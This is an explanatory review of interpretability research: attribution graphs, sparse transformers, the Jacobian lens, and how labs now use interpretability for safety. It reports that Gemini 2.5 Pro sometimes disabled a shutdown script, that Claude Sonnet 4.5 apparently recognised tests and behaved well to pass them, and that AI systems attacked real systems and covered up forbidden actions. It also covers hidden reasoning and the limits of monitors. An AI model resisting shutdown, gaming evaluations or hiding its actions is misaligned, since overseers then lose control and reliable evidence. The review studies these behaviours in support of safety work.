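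The transcoders miss part of what the MLP layers do. The average reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model, with 88 features active per token, and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 235 active. These errors can occur where an explanation is needed. When a user disguised a request for malware with odd spelling and capitals, Claude refused, but nearly everything in the graph at the disguised words was an error term, so the graph couldn't show how the model had recognised the request.

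Freezing attention leaves an even more basic gap, since the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why the model moved it. When a text mentions Aunt Sally and later repeats "Aunt", induction heads lead the model to predict "Sally", but the graph shows only that "Sally" appeared earlier. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows only that the model answered B because of features for the letter B. Two years earlier, Lieberum and colleagues had explained more of that step in Chinchilla by studying its attention heads.

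Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) added part of the missing explanation in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* by dividing each match score among pairs of features, one from each position. OpenAI researchers later judged that the method was progress but usually didn't produce simple circuits, because the same attention pattern tends to be spread over many heads.

A graph also includes only active features, but a model's answer can depend on a feature being inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer that are active by default, and features for well-known people suppress them. The model answers when asked about the basketball player Michael Jordan, but replies that it doesn't know when asked about an invented Michael Batkin. Lindsey and colleagues found the suppressed features by comparing the two prompts. With only one prompt, they would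 have had to choose among millions of inactive features.

Ameisen and colleagues tested whether the copy works as the original model does. The graph's estimate of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. They also made the same changes to the copy and the original. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew quickly over further layers. Their case studies used an easier test, in which they changed whole groups of features, chose the range of layers that had the largest effect, and mostly checked whether other features became more or less active.

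Anthropic says it takes a few hours of human effort to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words. Each graph also explains only one output token, so a 500-token answer would need 500 graphs, or 1,500 hours at three hours each. Many of those tokens would be routine, but someone would have to decide which ones. Current models also often write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer.

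### From one prompt to every prompt

A description that held for every prompt would avoid much of this repetition. Transcoders seem to offer one, because the virtual weight between two features doesn't depend on the text. But millions of features share the residual stream, so almost every pair has a nonzero virtual weight, including pairs that are never active together.

Anthropic researchers measured the problem in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. Their model has one layer, no normalisation and 2.9 million parameters. They wrote out every direct connection between its tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs, about 331 million weights in total.

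Some of these weights are mistakes. After the token "IN", the largest direct weight favours "utions", a continuation that never occurs in the training text. Other paths usually override it, so it does little harm, but someone reading the weights in order of size would start with it.

The researchers therefore measured how much each weight changes the model's predictions. Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.1. That still leaves about 50 million weights, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. The remaining weights are not all noise, since there were more helpful weights than original parameters. The researchers suspect that a better set of features would give a shorter description.

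### Readable features in untrained networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* pointed out that sparse autoencoders can find plausible features even in networks with random parameters. A random network still gives each token its own embedding, so the word "Dallas" produces distinct activations, and an autoencoder can learn a feature for it. The feature would be easy to label but would reflect the text more than anything the network had learned.

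The best reply is to change features and see how the model's output changes. For the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Lindsey and colleagues found a group of features for Texas. They suppressed these and activated California features taken from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". An untrained network has no knowledge of state capitals to redirect in this way. The graph also shows a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the route through Texas is only part of how the model gets its answer.

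This test supports particular groups of features, not the whole dictionary. Barez and colleagues list other known problems with sparse autoencoders, including features that never activate, duplicate features, and features that change when training starts from different random parameters.

Features can also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The features became narrower as the transcoder grew, so although a larger transcoder reconstructs more of the model, it leaves more features to group by hand.

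A second network may not be needed. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders did better than the model's neurons on every measure they used, but Arora and colleagues found circuits of neurons about as small as circuits of autoencoder features. The two groups used different models and selected neurons differently.

### Training models with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the model itself simpler. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

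They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, a program searched for the circuit, the smallest set of parts that could do the task with the rest of the model fixed at average values. At the same level of performance, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with a similar loss. Removing only the parts in the circuit badly damaged performance on the task.

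The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and nine connections. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines which mark the model writes. Unlike the Mary-and-John circuit, this one includes the MLP layer and is described down to individual weights.

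A second circuit led to a correct prediction about the model's mistakes. This circuit closes a list of numbers with one bracket, or with two if the list is inside another list. One head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1. But two among 40 give only 0.05, so the model should close a long nested list with only one bracket. The model did make this mistake on long lists, even with all its parts running. Ordinary models of similar ability made it too.

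Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a day of a researcher's time on each. Circuits for harder tasks still had parts that served several functions.

A sparse model also needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing, both to train and to run, as an ordinary model of the same ability. Making a model sparser also makes it less capable if the total number of parameters stays fixed. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues couldn't keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They expect sparse models will probably never match the most capable models.

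They see two ways around this. One is to train a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, in the hope that the same circuits recur in ordinary models. The other is to train a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary model, with "bridges" that translate between their activations at every layer. In a first test, they changed the sparse model's feature for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model, which became much more likely to write the other type of mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

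### Small circuits that the model doesn't use

*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, by a member of Anthropic's fellowship programme, repeated the main experiments using models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, and the advantage was less clear on the third. But some of the circuits were not what the models used.

In one test, the program had to find a circuit that writes "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's, a nonsense task the model had no reason to have learned. It found one with about 30 parts that was right more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 parts for the real task of choosing "he" or "she". The search can apparently build a new mechanism by choosing which parts to remove.

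A search can find a circuit that follows a different rule from the full model, as happened with a simplified version of the Mary-and-John task. The model had to continue texts such as "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged" with "her", matching the first name. In the texts used for the search, the two people were always of opposite sexes, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second name. The full model was right on 89% of these texts and on 81% of texts where both people were of the same sex, so it must mostly have used the first name. Of 100 searches, 77 found a circuit that did well on the original texts, but many of those circuits used the wrong rule and failed completely when both people were of the same sex.

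Layer normalisation can also distort the search's results. With most of the model removed, the same rescaling that causes some self-repair can make a few weak signals look decisive. Holding the normalisation divisor at its original value produced much larger circuits, which generalised better in one model but worse in another.

These results are evidence against the search method rather than against sparse training. The replication set removed parts to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to averages. Using averages might have produced more faithful circuits, but ones with about 100 parts, even for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun.

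In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked when each weight matters instead of searching for circuits. They set one weight in an MLP layer to zero, found the places in a large text where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. One weight, for example, mattered mainly near words for speaking, such as "called" and "shouted".

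They tested each rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it didn't. Suppose that removing the weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it where the rule applies leaves 0.0002 of that rise, the rule accounts for 80% of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else leaves 0.0009, the other places account for 10%. The score is the smaller of 80% and 90% (100% − 10%), so the rule scores 80% and passes the 75% threshold. A rule that applies to more than half of the text fails automatically.

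In the OpenAI model, 15% of the nonzero weights had a short rule that reliably passed on new text. The share was 9.6% in a sparse model trained on stories, 1.5% in an ordinary version of the story model, and 0.4% in Pythia-70M. Sparse training helps, but at least 85% of the nonzero weights in each sparse model still had no such rule. Even a rule that passes describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the computation.

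## What laboratories use interpretability for in practice

The companies that build the most capable models can inspect every activation in them. Interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic spent years trying to use that access to reverse-engineer whole networks, but both have since turned to narrower problems.

### Google DeepMind's turn to practical tests

In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind described its new approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team no longer aims to reverse-engineer models completely. It picks problems that matter for the safety of artificial general intelligence and judges a method by whether it helps solve them.

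The researchers were disappointed by how little ambitious work, including their own, had achieved. Some of the obstacles they list, such as superposition, self-repair and the errors of sparse autoencoders, also affect small models. Others come from the way people now use AI. Wang and colleagues had to explain how GPT-2 predicted one word after one sentence, but a current model may write thousands of words of reasoning, run software and react to the results. It chooses each word partly at random, and that word becomes input for the next, so an explanation has to cover thousands of runs of the network.

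Another, more positive reason for the team was that safety researchers can now directly study behaviours they had previously only imagined, such as recent models recognising that they are in a test.

The team now requires each project to have a *proxy task*, a measurable problem in a current model that stands in for one expected in future models. One example is finding a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model. The team made this change partly because it had spent much of 2024 reducing the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders without knowing how useful a lower error was. Proxy tasks can also mislead. A lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now" could get a perfect score and still miss real deception.

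Researchers may explore without a proxy task at first, but the team aims to know within two weeks whether an idea is working. It advises against starting in GPT-2 small, because findings there may be quirks of small models.

The team tries the simplest methods first, and in one investigation these were enough to explain a model's behaviour without examining its activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems on a computer, and its instructions warned that the computer would shut down before Gemini had finished. Gemini sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the researchers began by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. This suggested that Gemini was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the researchers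 added that the shutdown took absolute priority, Gemini always complied.

### Reasoning that models don't write down

That investigation worked because Gemini wrote down the reasoning that mattered. Researchers at Anthropic worry that models will do this less and less. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, people who read only a model's text will catch fewer problems and will need ways to monitor its activations.

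Lindsey gives this as one reason for the change in the team's priorities announced on December 3, 2026. The team's main aim had been to break networks down into interpretable components and describe how these produce behaviour. Over the past year, the team has moved towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic wants to use interpretability to find out why, and to explain the causes publicly. The answer often depends on what the model was representing when it acted, which its text may not reveal. Anthropic also hopes to predict how training will affect a model's behaviour.

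Lindsey's team still does basic research on how models reason and generalise, but at several levels of abstraction rather than only component by component.

### The Jacobian lens

Much of this work needs a quick way to see what a model is representing, even if nobody can explain how the model computed it. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced one such method, the *Jacobian lens*, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens turns the residual stream at any layer into a list of words that the model is disposed to say, now or later.

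An older tool, the *logit lens*, converts the residual stream from a middle layer to logits as if it had come from the last layer. In early layers the result is usually unreadable, perhaps because the model represents the same concept in a different direction there. The Jacobian lens first translates the stream into the last layer's format.

To find the translation, the researchers calculate how a tiny change to each number in the stream at layer ℓ and position t would change each number in the final stream, at that position and all later ones. A table of such slopes is called a Jacobian. They average these tables over many positions in 1,000 prompts:

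J(ℓ) = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t), over all prompts, all t and all t′ ≥ t

In GPT-2 small, this would give one matrix of 768 by 768 numbers for each layer. To read an activation h, they multiply it by that matrix, then apply the model's last normalisation and its output matrix W_U:

lens(h) = softmax(norm(h · J(ℓ)) · W_U)

This gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the researchers read the top few.

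Averaging over prompts is meant to separate what a direction generally tends to make the model output from its effect in one prompt. Suppose a small step in some direction raises the score of "Spanish" by 2 in each of four prompts. The same step raises the score of "Madrid" by 4 in one prompt and doesn't change it in the other three. The averages are 2 and 1, so the lens ranks "Spanish" higher, although "Madrid" gained more in one prompt.

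When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted. The lens showed "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer, along with words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness". On other prompts, the lens showed that the model had detected a bug in some code, or had identified suspicious search results as an attempt to manipulate it.

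A list of words can look meaningful by accident, so the researchers also changed the activations. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes a test in which they altered the representation of "Spanish" that the lens had found while Claude processed a Spanish passage. Claude then answered a question that depended on the language with "Victor Hugo", a French author, but it still continued the passage in good Spanish when asked. Claude therefore seems to represent the language in at least two ways, one for reasoning about it and one for writing in it, and the lens finds only the first.

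Gurnee and colleagues got a similar result when they suppressed everything the lens can read. The model still wrote fluently but did poorly at more complex reasoning. They compare this result to global workspace theory, which holds that people become conscious of information when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. They take no position on whether the model has experiences.

The best evidence that a model reasons with representations of things it might say comes from a training experiment. If it does reason this way, changing what it would say should change what it does. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour also improved in uninterrupted conversations, which they hadn't trained it on. Words such as "honest" now appeared in the lens there, and removing these representations undid most of the improvement.

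### Where the lens fails

The lens lists only single tokens, so it needs an extension to show concepts that take several. In roughly the first third of the model, the lens's output is mostly noise. Most of what a model represents lies outside the part of the stream that the lens can read. The model may be treating a situation as fake even if "fake" is missing from the list.

The average can also be misleading. If nine positions have a slope of 1 and a tenth has a slope of −50, the average is −4.1, which describes none of them. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) group similar activations, calculate a Jacobian for each group, and combine the Jacobians using learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly discard groups that give poor results. The resulting J++ lens showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning better than the earlier version, though they present this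 work as preliminary.

*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* tested the lens on GPT-2 small, the model that Wang and colleagues studied, and found that it did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers compared. In GPT-2 medium, it did better at only one of 23 layers, and by a single place in a ranking. More data didn't help. GPT-2 may be too small to have the kind of workspace that Gurnee and colleagues describe. But if early and late layers really use different formats, correcting for that should have helped at least a little.

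Even a perfect lens would show what a model represents, not how the model computes it. Golden notes that a Jacobian can do more in simple ReLU networks, such as give an exact linear account of the output for one input. The Jacobian lens is not exact in this way because it averages over prompts.

These limits matter less if researchers use the lens to decide what to test next. A commenter on *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, an outside review that Anthropic requested, calls the lens a tool for generating hypotheses. *Anthropic's J-Lens a research engineer's analysis* found that using the lens to monitor a model as it generates text adds almost no computation if the lens checks for only a small set of words.

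### Investigating unwanted behaviour

When a model does something unwanted, investigators look at what it was representing at the time and form a hypothesis about the cause. They then change the activations or the prompt to see whether the behaviour changes as predicted. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists several reports on unwanted behaviour, including one from October 2026 on unintended actions during the company's tests and internal use of Claude.

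Some tools describe activations in sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. One writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. If the description leaves out something important, the reconstruction gets worse. But the training doesn't directly reward true descriptions.

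Anthropic used these descriptions when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. They suggested that Claude sometimes believed it was in a test without saying so, and the researchers confirmed the findings with independent methods. In a separate benchmark, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with access to the descriptions did better than the baselines and could succeed without seeing the model's training data.

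Internal evidence can also show whether a safety measure worked. Developers sometimes try to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, then check that it fails questions on the subject. A low score alone doesn't show whether the knowledge was removed or only hidden. Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of the altered and original models, using a test of knowledge about cyberattacks, and found that most of the methods they examined seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

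One of the best-known investigations took place before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model might have become better behaved, or it might have recognised the tests and chosen the most ethical action in order to pass.

Lindsey's team found a direction in the activations linked to recognising a test. They needed only two contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. If v is the difference between the activations on the two prompts, steering the model away from that direction means replacing each activation h with

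h′ = h − αv

where α sets the strength of the change. With the direction subtracted, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases, according to Google DeepMind.

That is good evidence that the 0% was misleading, but it doesn't show how often the model would misbehave in real use. The true rate could be higher than 8%, because steering only partly removed the model's recognition of tests. It could also be lower, because an artificial change to the activations can cause misbehaviour by itself. Researchers at Google DeepMind say that ruling out such side effects is a core difficulty of this kind of work. The result also doesn't show how the model recognises a test.

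### Whether full understanding was the right goal

Some researchers think the field should never have made complete reverse-engineering its main goal. One of them, who had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of open problems in AI safety, responded to Google DeepMind's announcement by saying that the outcome was entirely foreseeable. Some evidence supports this view. Well-equipped teams have worked for years without coming close to a complete explanation of a frontier model, while two prompts were enough to expose a misleading safety test.

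Nanda, once a leading advocate of the ambitious approach, now says in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out". Wiblin, the interviewer, summarises Nanda as believing that the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead.

The main reply is that nobody can tell in advance which basic research will prove useful. Another commenter on the announcement argues that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse science if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. Google DeepMind's researchers concede that this might be true but disagree among themselves about how much weight to give it. They want some of the field to continue such work, but think it already attracts too many people because researchers enjoy it.

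Some in the industry are also still interested in the ambitious approach. OpenAI has discussed buying or working with Goodfire, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

A more moderate position is that partial tools are enough for many purposes, whether or not full understanding is possible. For example, an investigator may only need to know whether a model recognised that it was being tested, and can check the answer by intervening on the model. Several commenters on the announcement think a series of modest improvements could greatly reduce the risks from AI, even if none solves the whole problem. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, likewise argues for research that people can test on today's models.

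*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that this approach will displace research aimed at understanding models. Methods that examine a model's activations require more resources than methods that read its text, yet they have to compete on the same measures. Research will survive only if it improves the score, and it may not teach anyone how the model works. The post also criticises Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tool for describing activations in sentences, because users can't trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the description may be invented.

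Google DeepMind argues that a proxy task can test understanding itself. Searching for a model's hidden goal is such a test because the researchers don't know the goal in advance. Researchers can also test a theory about a model by predicting what an intervention will do. These tests suit ideas that already yield predictions, but they are less useful for research that may take years to produce any.

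Partial tools are least convincing as evidence that a model will never do something. A monitor can miss behaviour its designers didn't anticipate, as tests set in 2023 would miss a model that writes insecure code only in 2024. A harmful process could also lie outside the part of the residual stream that the Jacobian lens reads. To rule out such a process, researchers would need to account for everything in the model that could affect the behaviour, which is much closer to full understanding.

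Nanda doesn't dispute that people would want such guarantees, but thinks models are too complicated and messy for interpretability to realistically provide them. If that is right, developers will have to rely on several imperfect methods rather than a complete explanation. They can use each method to check the others, as in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, but the methods offer much less protection if they all miss the same problem.
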